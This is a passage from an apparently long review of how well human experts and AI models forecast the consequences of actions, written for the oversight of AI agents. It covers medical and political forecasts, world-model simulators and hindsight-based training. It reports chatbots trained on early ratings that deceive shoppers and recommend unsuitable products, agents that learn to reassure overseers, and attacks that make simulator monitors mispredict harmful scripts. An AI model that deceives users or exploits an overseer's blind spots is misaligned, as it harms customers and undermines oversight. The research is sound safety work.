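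With only 43 projects, a few unusually good or bad researchers could also have affected the averages. All the ideas were about prompting techniques, which are quick to test, and much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A current model might write plans that hold up better, or plans that are even more persuasive in advance, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap in 2025. The reviewers' difficulty in predicting which ideas would succeed seems more likely to persist with newer models, because they also had it with ideas by human researchers.

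### Doctors' forecasts of survival

When doctors estimate how long a patient will live, they predict what will happen, but usually not how a particular action would change it. Their track record is therefore only an analogy for oversight, although their forecasts affect important decisions.

In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors to predict the survival of 468 patients they had just referred to hospices in Chicago. The doctors gave their best guesses to the researchers, so they had no need to soften them for the patient. Half the patients died within 24 days. Only 20% of the predictions were within a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. Such errors may partly explain why patients typically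 got one month of hospice care when doctors thought they should get three.

The longest predictions were the most exaggerated. Predictions of up to 30 days were too long by 192% on average, and those of more than 180 days by 1,872%. Some of this difference is due to the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse, because selecting the longest predictions tends to select overestimates.

Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, which studied 1,833 cancer patients in England and Wales. For each patient, a doctor and a nurse agreed on a prediction of whether the patient would live for days, weeks or months. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The doctors also gave probabilities of survival, which were very accurate on average. Their average estimate of the chance of surviving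 60 days was 43.1%, and 43.2% of the patients survived that long.

The two studies differ partly because their participants answered different questions. The doctors in the English and Welsh study were right only 32% of the time when they had to choose among ten narrower periods. In an earlier study, *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005), Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues asked oncologists how long the worst-off 10%, the middle patient and the best-off 10% of similar patients would live. The oncologists' answers matched well with how long the 102 patients lived. So people who give a poor single estimate may still have a good idea of the range.

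Predictions that are accurate on average can still be dangerously wrong about individuals, though. The doctors studied by Stone and colleagues were right 77% of the time when they predicted death within a week, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week. An overseer with this record would usually be right when it raised an alarm but would miss most disasters.

In the same data, the doctors did know less about the more distant future, but the decline was much gentler than their raw scores suggest. Stone and colleagues used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the patient survived, 0 if not), so lower is better. The doctors' score worsened from 0.016 for survival to the next day to 0.183 for survival to 60 days. But nearly everyone survives one day, which makes that question easy. Giving every patient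 the overall survival rate for each period would have scored 0.024 at one day and 0.245 at 60 days. The doctors did about 34% better than that at one day, 41% better at a week and 25% better at 60 days.

In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists underestimated survival in 43.5% of cases and overestimated it in 23%. Their confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy, so an overseer's confidence may be a poor guide to which of its judgments need checking.

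### Political forecasts, training and teams

The best-known evidence against expert forecasters comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades (Long Now Foundation, 2007). The experts rated the likelihood of each of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than an algorithm that always predicted more of the same. Collins adds in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that expertise raised confidence more than accuracy. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything.

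Tetlock's later work was much more encouraging. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe a two-year forecasting competition with 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and some to take a 45-minute course that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. In the second year they put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom they called *superforecasters*, into teams of their own.

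They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5. These are the average scores in the second year:

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Trained individuals | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Untrained teams | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Trained teams | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

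Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last week, often months later. Luck can't explain this, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and superforecasters did not. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues also found that skill was consistent over time among 743 participants. But superforecasters had proven ability and able teammates, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed. Training helped less than teamwork, though it is impressive that 45 minutes of it made any difference over most of a year.

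People in the tournament could look things up, discuss a question and revise their forecasts for about 100 days on average. An overseer who has to approve an action now is in the position of the first-week forecasters, and often has minutes instead of days. The events also didn't depend on the forecasts, whereas training can shape an agent's proposals to look good to the overseer.

Pooling many people's forecasts can also help. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2022) reports that expert communities predicted whether social science findings would replicate with an average accuracy of 66% in surveys and 73% in prediction markets, where people trade bets on the outcome. The psychologists whom Bowen scored individually were forecasting one of the same sets of replications.

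However, averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. When Wang and colleagues asked 405 laypeople whether 89 studies would replicate, the average forecast was above 50% for every study, but only 40% of the studies replicated. Bowen's figures allow a rough estimate of how much pooling could have helped the behavioural scientists. If they overestimate by some amount on average, the squared error of their pooled forecast is at least the square of that amount.

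| Study | Squared error of individuals | Lowest possible error after pooling | Error of the no-effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| Flu vaccines | 64.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Nudge trials | 54.6 | 11.4 | 7.5 |

Pooling forecasts could have removed most of the error in the flu study and the nudge trials, but very little in the gym study. Even in the best case, the pooled forecasts would have been less accurate than predicting no effect, though the uncertainty for the flu study is too large to be sure. Similarly, if all the overseers on a panel underestimate delayed breakage, their pooled prediction will underestimate it too.

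### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts about AI have erred in the opposite direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

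Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, though his comparison is informal and includes his own predictions. Many of the misses also have a common cause, the failure to see that progress had sped up, so they are closer to one error than to dozens of separate ones.

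Predicting no change, which did so well against the behavioural scientists, would have done terribly here. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent, faster trend would continue, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older one. Past cases help only if the forecaster knows which of them still apply. An overseer whose expectations come from last year's agents may underestimate both what a new agent can achieve and how much damage it can do.

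The reactions of people and institutions may be even harder to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. The scenario's technical forecasts were mostly accurate, but its political and cultural ones mostly were not.

### When people predict well

Forecasts often improve when people use a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in similar cases. The tournament course taught people to look for base rates, and Bowen recommends that behavioural scientists start from the assumption that nudges have no effect. Overseers of agents could often find useful base rates. For example, an administrator may know how often system upgrades broke something last year, which is a better starting point than how sensible the latest proposal sounds. An overseer judging a research plan with no close precedent has much less evidence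 of this kind.

Fast and clear feedback probably helps too, although none of these studies tested it separately. Participants in the tournament saw their scores and rankings. Years of practice without such scoring seem to help less reliably. The most experienced quarter of doctors in the Chicago study made fewer errors, but *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* cites a review of survival predictions that found no consistent benefit from experience, and no improvement in accuracy from the oldest studies to the newest.

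Unlike doctors, overseers of agents may see hundreds of similar commands a day and learn within seconds whether each one ran, which should make them good at predicting immediate failures. But if a service breaks a month later, they may never connect the failure with the command they approved. They also don't find out what would have happened if they had allowed an action they blocked, so they can be too cautious for years without seeing any evidence of it.

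## How well do AI models predict the consequences of actions and plans?

The overseer can also be an AI model, which has usually been trained on accounts of far more experiments and computer failures than any one person has read about. Most of the evidence on how well such models predict consequences comes from machine-learning experiments, whose results researchers can check easily, and from computer environments, where a model has to predict the effect of a command or click.

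### Picking the better of two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). For example, both ideas might be ways to *jailbreak* a chatbot (get round its safety training). The ideas and results came from conference papers, and the winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea had appeared after the cut-off date of GPT-4.1's training data, so the model couldn't have learned the result from that data.

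Without further training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% of the pairs right, even though it could search earlier papers, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues then trained it on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, which raised its accuracy to 77%. To score a model, they asked it about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and counted its answer as wrong if it changed.

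They also compared this system with 25 researchers in natural language processing. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. The majority view was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than a coin flip, while the system was right for 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system, but this overstates human accuracy because those researchers were selected by their results on the same pairs. Mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled the researchers but rarely the system.

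A harder test used 33 pairs, each comparing an existing method with a new idea from the ideation–execution study that was still unpublished. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). Coin flips would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system can judge new ideas. Unpublished results are the best protection against leaked answers, but they are hard to collect in large numbers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI test for biology that has only 21 unpublished results.

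Small models, too, can learn to predict which of two research ideas will score higher. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The researchers excluded pairs with nearly equal scores, which are the hardest to predict, but an overseer also loses little by getting those wrong.

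Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward model to train AI systems that propose ideas. Their system might be less accurate on ideas from AI systems trained this way, because the training would favour ideas that it overrates.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

An overseer often needs to know how large an effect will be, for instance to decide whether an experiment is worth running. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict numerical scores. The experiments were changes to working programs for eight machine-learning competitions, such as recognising dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Three of the models proposed 288 changes in total, half meant to improve the program's score and half meant to worsen it while still looking reasonable. The forecasting model saw the program,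 its current score and the exact code change, and predicted the new score. Some runs failed or produced no usable prediction, which left 269 changes to analyse.

The table gives the results. $R^2$ is 1 if predictions and results lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column is calculated from the others by dividing $R^2$ by the predicted change per unit of actual change.

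| Model | $R^2$ | Correct direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The best model's predictions left about half the variation unexplained, but they are still useful for choosing among many ideas. Bansal and colleagues estimate, assuming bell-curve distributions, that Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea available, compared with 36% for Kimi K3's.

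The paper concludes that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations of the results on that task, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But an overseer has to start from the prediction, and the predictions exaggerate differences in improvement. Each extra standard deviation of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted came with only about 0.8 of real improvement, and for Kimi K3 about 0.6. Both findings are correct, because an imperfect forecaster can miss much of the largest changes and still exaggerate the changes it does predict. An overseer who chooses the option with the most promising forecast should therefore expect less improvement than the model predicts, as with the optimizer's curse.

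Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for a task on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for one on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A forecaster's accuracy on one task may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even within the same field. Individual errors could also be large. One proposal for the dog task was to penalise large weights in the first classifier ten times more strongly. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would worsen the score by 1.29 units, but the score improved by 1.00.

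The models didn't favour their own ideas when predicting results, which matters if an AI overseer has to judge a copy of itself. They did sometimes misjudge which ideas to propose. Fable 5.1's suggested improvements raised the score 88% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra's and 52% for Kimi K3's.

Bansal and colleagues ran each change once, so some of the apparent forecasting error is random variation between training runs. The experiments were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes per run, and larger projects could be harder to predict.

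### What records of earlier experiments add

More reasoning helped the strongest models in that study. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found that showing the model the results of earlier experiments can help much more. They collected 2,653 records from nine research set-ups, including training small language models and making an existing model run faster. The experiments had used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

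They used a *Spearman correlation* to measure how well a model ranked new experiments. It is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. In one set-up, the correlations of 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum only increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at low effort increased it to 0.89.

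Records from other set-ups helped less and could mislead. In one case, similar changes to a training method called Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method based on the most similar past cases predicted an improvement of 0.018. But the new set-up already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without seeing any records, had predicted that the result would worsen by 0.035. An overseer with a long list of past upgrades could make the same mistake if the computer being upgraded has a different configuration from those on the list.

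A method can rank experiments well overall and still miss the best ones. In the set-up for making a model run faster, Claude Opus 5 with records had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for the simple statistical method. Wang and colleagues then had each method pick three candidates out of 16. On average, the best of Claude's picks was 2.53 tokens (pieces of text) per second slower than the best candidate, while the best of the simple method's picks was 1.62 slower. Claude with records chose better than the simple method in the other four set-ups where the researchers compared the two on records from the same set-up.

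### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

A model can choose experiments well even if it often mispredicts their results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

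They also tested prediction directly, on 1,173 experiments from four of the problems. Each model predicted an experiment's score from its description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. Predicting no change in score gave an average error of 0.61, relative to the usual change between experiments. A perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment can give a different result. The models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

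Opus 5.5 could beat the experts despite such errors because it received the result of each experiment before choosing the next one. A wrong prediction wasted some computing time, but the result helped it choose better experiments afterwards. An overseer approving a single irreversible command or a year-long research plan can't correct itself this way.

Claude Opus 5.0 also seemed to do worse with less clear feedback. Its efficiency fell by about half when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, but four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between repeated runs and ignored differences smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

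Proposals for AI safety research are harder to check, because it may be unclear what would count as success. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and clearly preferred one proposal. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and all the other models were within the range expected from guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

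However, the correct answer in TASTE is the one an expert preferred, regardless of how the research turned out. Before the discussions and the selection of confident judgements, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The reviewers studied by Si and colleagues were also poor at predicting which ideas would work. A model could therefore predict outcomes well despite a low score on TASTE, and one that matched the experts perfectly would share their mistakes.

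### Forecasts of real-world events

There is less evidence on how well models predict politics, economics and other events outside the laboratory. Mule and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models were nearly as accurate as crowds of competitive human forecasters. Models have improved greatly since, so those studies can't show how the best current models compare with superforecasters.

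Earlier studies cited by Bansal and colleagues found that models overestimate effects in social science experiments, as the behavioural scientists in Bowen's analysis did, and that they give probabilities too close to 50% on yes-or-no questions. In the first version of the Python example, the upgrade is worthwhile only if the chance of breakage is below 10%, so a model that reports 15% when the true chance is 4% would block a worthwhile upgrade. The same bias would make a danger that is more likely than not seem less likely than it is.

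### Simulating a computer with a language model

To judge a command, an overseer needs to know what it will do to a particular computer. A *language world model* tries to predict this by writing the text that the computer would return. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) expresses the idea as

$$\hat{o}_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid d,h_t,a_t)$$

where $d$ is a description of the environment, $h_t$ is the history of actions and responses so far, $a_t$ is the proposed action, and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted response, or *observation*. The symbol $p_\theta$ stands for the language model.

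For the Python upgrade, the prompt would describe the operating system and installed packages, list the earlier commands with their output, and end with the upgrade command. The model would then predict the terminal's output. Once this output is added to the history, the agent can propose another command, and repeating these steps produces a whole rollout without running any commands on the real machine. But the model's mistakes become part of the history too, and later predictions build on them.

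*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes models trained on more than 10 million recorded runs to predict the results of an agent's actions. The models cover seven types of environment, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones. Example predictions include a Python script running out of memory and the checkout screen that appears after an agent taps "Buy Now". The Qwen Team compared the predictions with real responses and found that their model did better than the leading general models.

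In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a predicted response exactly matched the real one. They tested general models given three examples and smaller models trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model, with a trained model of 7 billion parameters. For the last column, seven agents carried out tasks inside the trained simulator, and Li and colleagues replayed their actions in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the replayed actions succeeded as often as those of agents that worked in the real environment from the start.

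| Environment | Exact matches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exact matches, trained model | Success ratio after replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | – |

Training helped in every environment, but the simulator was much more reliable in small worlds with fixed rules than in open-ended ones. Exact matching can mark a correct prediction wrong, since two different sentences can describe the same situation. That may explain why TextWorld had many inexact predictions but a high success ratio.

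The ratio varied widely between agents. In TextWorld, every run by GPT-4o-mini succeeded in the simulator, but only 69% of them succeeded when replayed in the real environment. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 100% to 76%. For each of the other five agents, at least 96% of runs succeeded in the real environment. An overseer relying on this simulator would have mistakenly approved nearly a third of GPT-4o-mini's runs.

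Real computers have far more hidden details than these test worlds. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the full state may be too large to fit in a prompt, so the model may lack the one fact that determines the result. In the running example, that fact could be that a package manager relies on the old version of Python.

### How average accuracy can hide rare disasters

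Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands and 10 of them would break a service. As in the first example, a command that works is worth +10, one that breaks a service −90, and a blocked one 0. The overseer blocks every command the forecaster predicts will be harmful.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Harmful commands approved | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no harm | 99.0% | 10 | 9,000 |
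| Catches 8 of the 10, with 40 false alarms | 95.8% | 2 | 9,320 |

The less accurate forecaster is more useful. If each breakage were worth −900, the totals would be 900 and 7,700. The accuracy figures would not change, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, however much damage it does.

Other measures can also hide serious errors. Jaffe and Sherburn capped each prediction error at twice the usual change between experiments, so that a few extreme misses wouldn't dominate the average. This is sensible when comparing models, but it makes a huge miss count the same as a moderate one. Scoring a simulator on whether it matches a computer's output can miss errors too, because a harmful action may print nothing. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* gives the example of deleting a file. A simulator that predicts an empty response gets full marks for that step, even if its later predictions treat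 the file as still there.

The errors may also be concentrated where they matter most. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could make language world models mispredict some kinds of terminal script up to 95% of the time, which could lead an agent to run a harmful command. A simulator with this weakness will still get a high average score on a test if such scripts are rare in it.

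To find such a weakness, testers need to report the share of harmful outcomes a model misses, and they need enough harmful cases to measure that share accurately. Even if a model catches all 30 harmful commands in a test, its true miss rate could be almost 10%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If 1% of an agent's commands are harmful, testers would have to examine about 3,000 commands to find 30 harmful ones. They can save time by writing harmful commands themselves, but a model that recognises those may still miss the ones an agent proposes by accident.

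## How much better are judgements made after the outcome is known?

If people and models often mispredict consequences, an obvious remedy is to ask for their judgement once the outcome is known. Two experiments measured how much this helps. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on the preferences of simulated customers, who judged the service either straight after the conversation or after finding out whether their purchase was suitable. Hindsight made a large difference to the chatbots. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, asked four AI models to correct an agent's mistake, either after the agent had failed or while it was still working. Hindsight clearly helped only one of the models.

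### Why early ratings reward false promises

The foresight value of a conversation, as defined earlier, is what the customer expects to gain from it. Liang and colleagues define its *hindsight value* $H$ as what the customer has really gained by a later time. If the conversation ends at step $T$ and the customer then acts for $N$ more steps, this is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$H=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

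where $P$ is how the world really behaves, whatever the customer believes about it.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic. Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen and none of the televisions in the shop has one. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot says that none of the televisions is suitable, the customer leaves and both values are 0. If it recommends one anyway and the customer believes it, the foresight value is nearly 1 and the hindsight value is −1.

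Training on foresight ratings therefore favours the false answer, and training on hindsight ratings favours the honest one.

The error in a hindsight judgement depends on how long the evaluator waits. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator compares two chatbots after $N$ steps, the measured difference in value is wrong by at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With one step per day and $\gamma = 0.99$, that fraction is 73% after 30 days and 2.5% after a year. These figures are worst cases, and a week is long enough to wait if nearly all the consequences of a purchase appear by then.

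### The shopping experiment

Each simulated customer chose among three products and had one absolute requirement, such as an 8K screen. Every product had a price and eight features, and its description could confirm a feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. Only the chatbot had these descriptions, so the customer had to ask.

In some scenarios the customer also wanted the lowest price. The value of a suitable purchase was then the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, paying $1,860 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would have a value of 0.77.

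The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are small by current standards. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided at each shop whether to buy something, and then chose the shop whose service it preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such preferences for each chatbot.

In the version closest to ordinary RLHF, the customer chose a shop without learning anything about the outcome. With *partial hindsight*, the customer first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased product had the required feature. With *full hindsight*, the customer first received all the information. Liang and colleagues call training with simulated outcomes *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS).

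The experiments used two training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) repeatedly samples new answers and reinforces those that a reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot to fit a fixed set of preferences, without a separate reward model. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction is the customer's rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to between −1 and 1 to be comparable with true utility.

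| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When customers judged before the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell sharply. The PPO chatbot ended with almost perfect ratings and a utility of −0.71, so on average its customers would have done better to buy nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative value, so at least 71% of them must have bought something without the feature they needed.

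Partial hindsight made the utility positive and reduced the difference between satisfaction and utility from 1.68 to 0.23 with PPO. Full hindsight also made the two similar. A utility of 0.18 is far below 1, but in some scenarios no product was suitable, so even a perfect chatbot couldn't have averaged 1.

Early ratings did significantly more damage with PPO than with DPO. This fits the earlier point that training is a form of selection. PPO keeps producing new answers and can find ones that the reward model overrates, while DPO learns only from answers already collected.

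A chatbot trained with partial hindsight could also mislead customers about products they didn't buy without their finding out. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. The chatbot said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The customer would have no reason to complain after learning that it had adjustable racks, because this wouldn't reveal that the cheaper model had them too.

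### Ratings from people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, one on early ratings and the other on partial hindsight. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten scenarios. The researchers assigned the product requirement, and participants chose which questions to ask and read answers that the chatbot had generated in advance. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave another rating, and buyers could return the product.

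| Measure | Trained on early ratings | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

These figures directly compare foresight and hindsight, since the same people rated the same conversations twice. They first rated the worse chatbot slightly higher, but with hindsight they rated the better one more than a point higher. Early ratings of the chatbot trained on such ratings did not correlate significantly with how well its customers did. In the ten scenarios, that chatbot gave false information 80% of the time, compared with 0% for the one trained with hindsight.

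The differences are highly significant, but the study used only ten scenarios with answers written in advance, so all 200 people saw variations on a few conversations. They also had no money at stake and could not check the chatbot's claims. A real shopper who can look up a television's specifications might be harder to mislead.

Liang and colleagues checked whether the simulated customer was a good substitute for people by having 30 people judge each of another ten scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, though a true rate of agreement with the majority of only about 75% could plausibly produce ten matches out of ten.

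The effects seem to extend beyond shopping. In the published version of their work, Liang and colleagues report similar benefits for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. They also tested the trained models on HaluEval, a benchmark in which a model has to decide whether a text contains made-up information. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Questions and answers | Dialogue | Summaries |
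|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before this training | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| After training on early ratings | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| After training with hindsight | 58% | 62% | 60% |

About two thirds of the difference between the two trained models comes from the harm done by early ratings, and the rest from improvement with hindsight. A few days of training on a simulated shop made the model worse at recognising false statements in general.

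### Why a flawed simulator can still help

Real consequences can take months to appear, and developers shouldn't expose people to harmful ones to collect ratings. RLHS avoids both problems by simulating what happens after the conversation. The simulator doesn't have to be very good. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, true utility after PPO training was 0.12 instead of 0.18. Training on early ratings gave −0.71, so the weaker simulator achieved about 93% of the improvement.

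A simulator can be wrong about the world and still remove the reward for persuasion. In the first version of the Python example, a working upgrade is worth +10, a broken system −90 and a virtual environment +6, and the true chance of breakage is 20%. Suppose an evaluator estimates that chance correctly at first, but lowers the estimate to 2% when the agent adds that the upgrade is routine. The top row of this table shows the evaluator's scores for the upgrade, and the rows below it show the scores based on two simulators.

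| Source of the prediction | Plain proposal | Proposal with reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator (20%, or 2% after reassurance) | −10 | +8 |
| Simulator that predicts a 10% chance | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator that predicts a 2% chance | +8 | +8 |

Training on the evaluator's scores teaches the agent to reassure people. Reassurance doesn't change the simulator's predictions, but those predictions can still be biased. When the simulator estimates the danger at 10%, half the true figure, the virtual environment still scores higher than the upgrade. At an estimate of 2%, the upgrade scores higher every time. The simulator's bias has then replaced the evaluator's, and training will favour any action whose harm the simulator fails to predict.

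In the shop, the chatbot's words should influence what the simulated customer buys, since that is how advice works, but not whether the television has an 8K screen. It is harder to separate these two kinds of influence for an agent that runs commands. Imgrund and colleagues put their attacks on language world models in the terminal scripts themselves, and a simulator can't predict what a script will do without reading it.

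The shopping experiment was an easy test for the simulator, because the product descriptions settled whether a purchase was suitable. The simulator mainly had to work out what a customer would do after hearing the advice. Nobody has a similar record of which system upgrades will break a service next month, so a simulator for that task would have to predict the same consequences that the overseer gets wrong.

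### A lucky outcome can hide a bad decision

People tend to judge a decision by its result, which is called *outcome bias*. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic experiment on this bias with 692 people. Participants rated the quality of the same medical decision more highly when it had turned out well.

The same bias would affect an overseer of the Python upgrade. With a 20% chance of breakage, four upgrades in five go well, and an overseer that looks only at the result will approve of them. An overseer that predicted a 15% chance would be slightly too optimistic, but it would value the upgrade at −5 and reject it every time. A fairly good forecast can therefore be a better guide to a single decision than the outcome.

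Training uses many outcomes, so the luck tends to average out. If the agent proposes the upgrade a hundred times, about 20 systems will break and the average reward will be close to the correct −10. Averaging works less well for rare disasters. If an action goes badly wrong once in a thousand times, there is a 90% chance that a hundred real outcomes will include no disaster. Developers can run a simulation thousands of times, but this helps only if the simulator produces the disaster at roughly the right rate. Some researchers argue that rewarding outcomes can also invite reward hacking spread over several steps.

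### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

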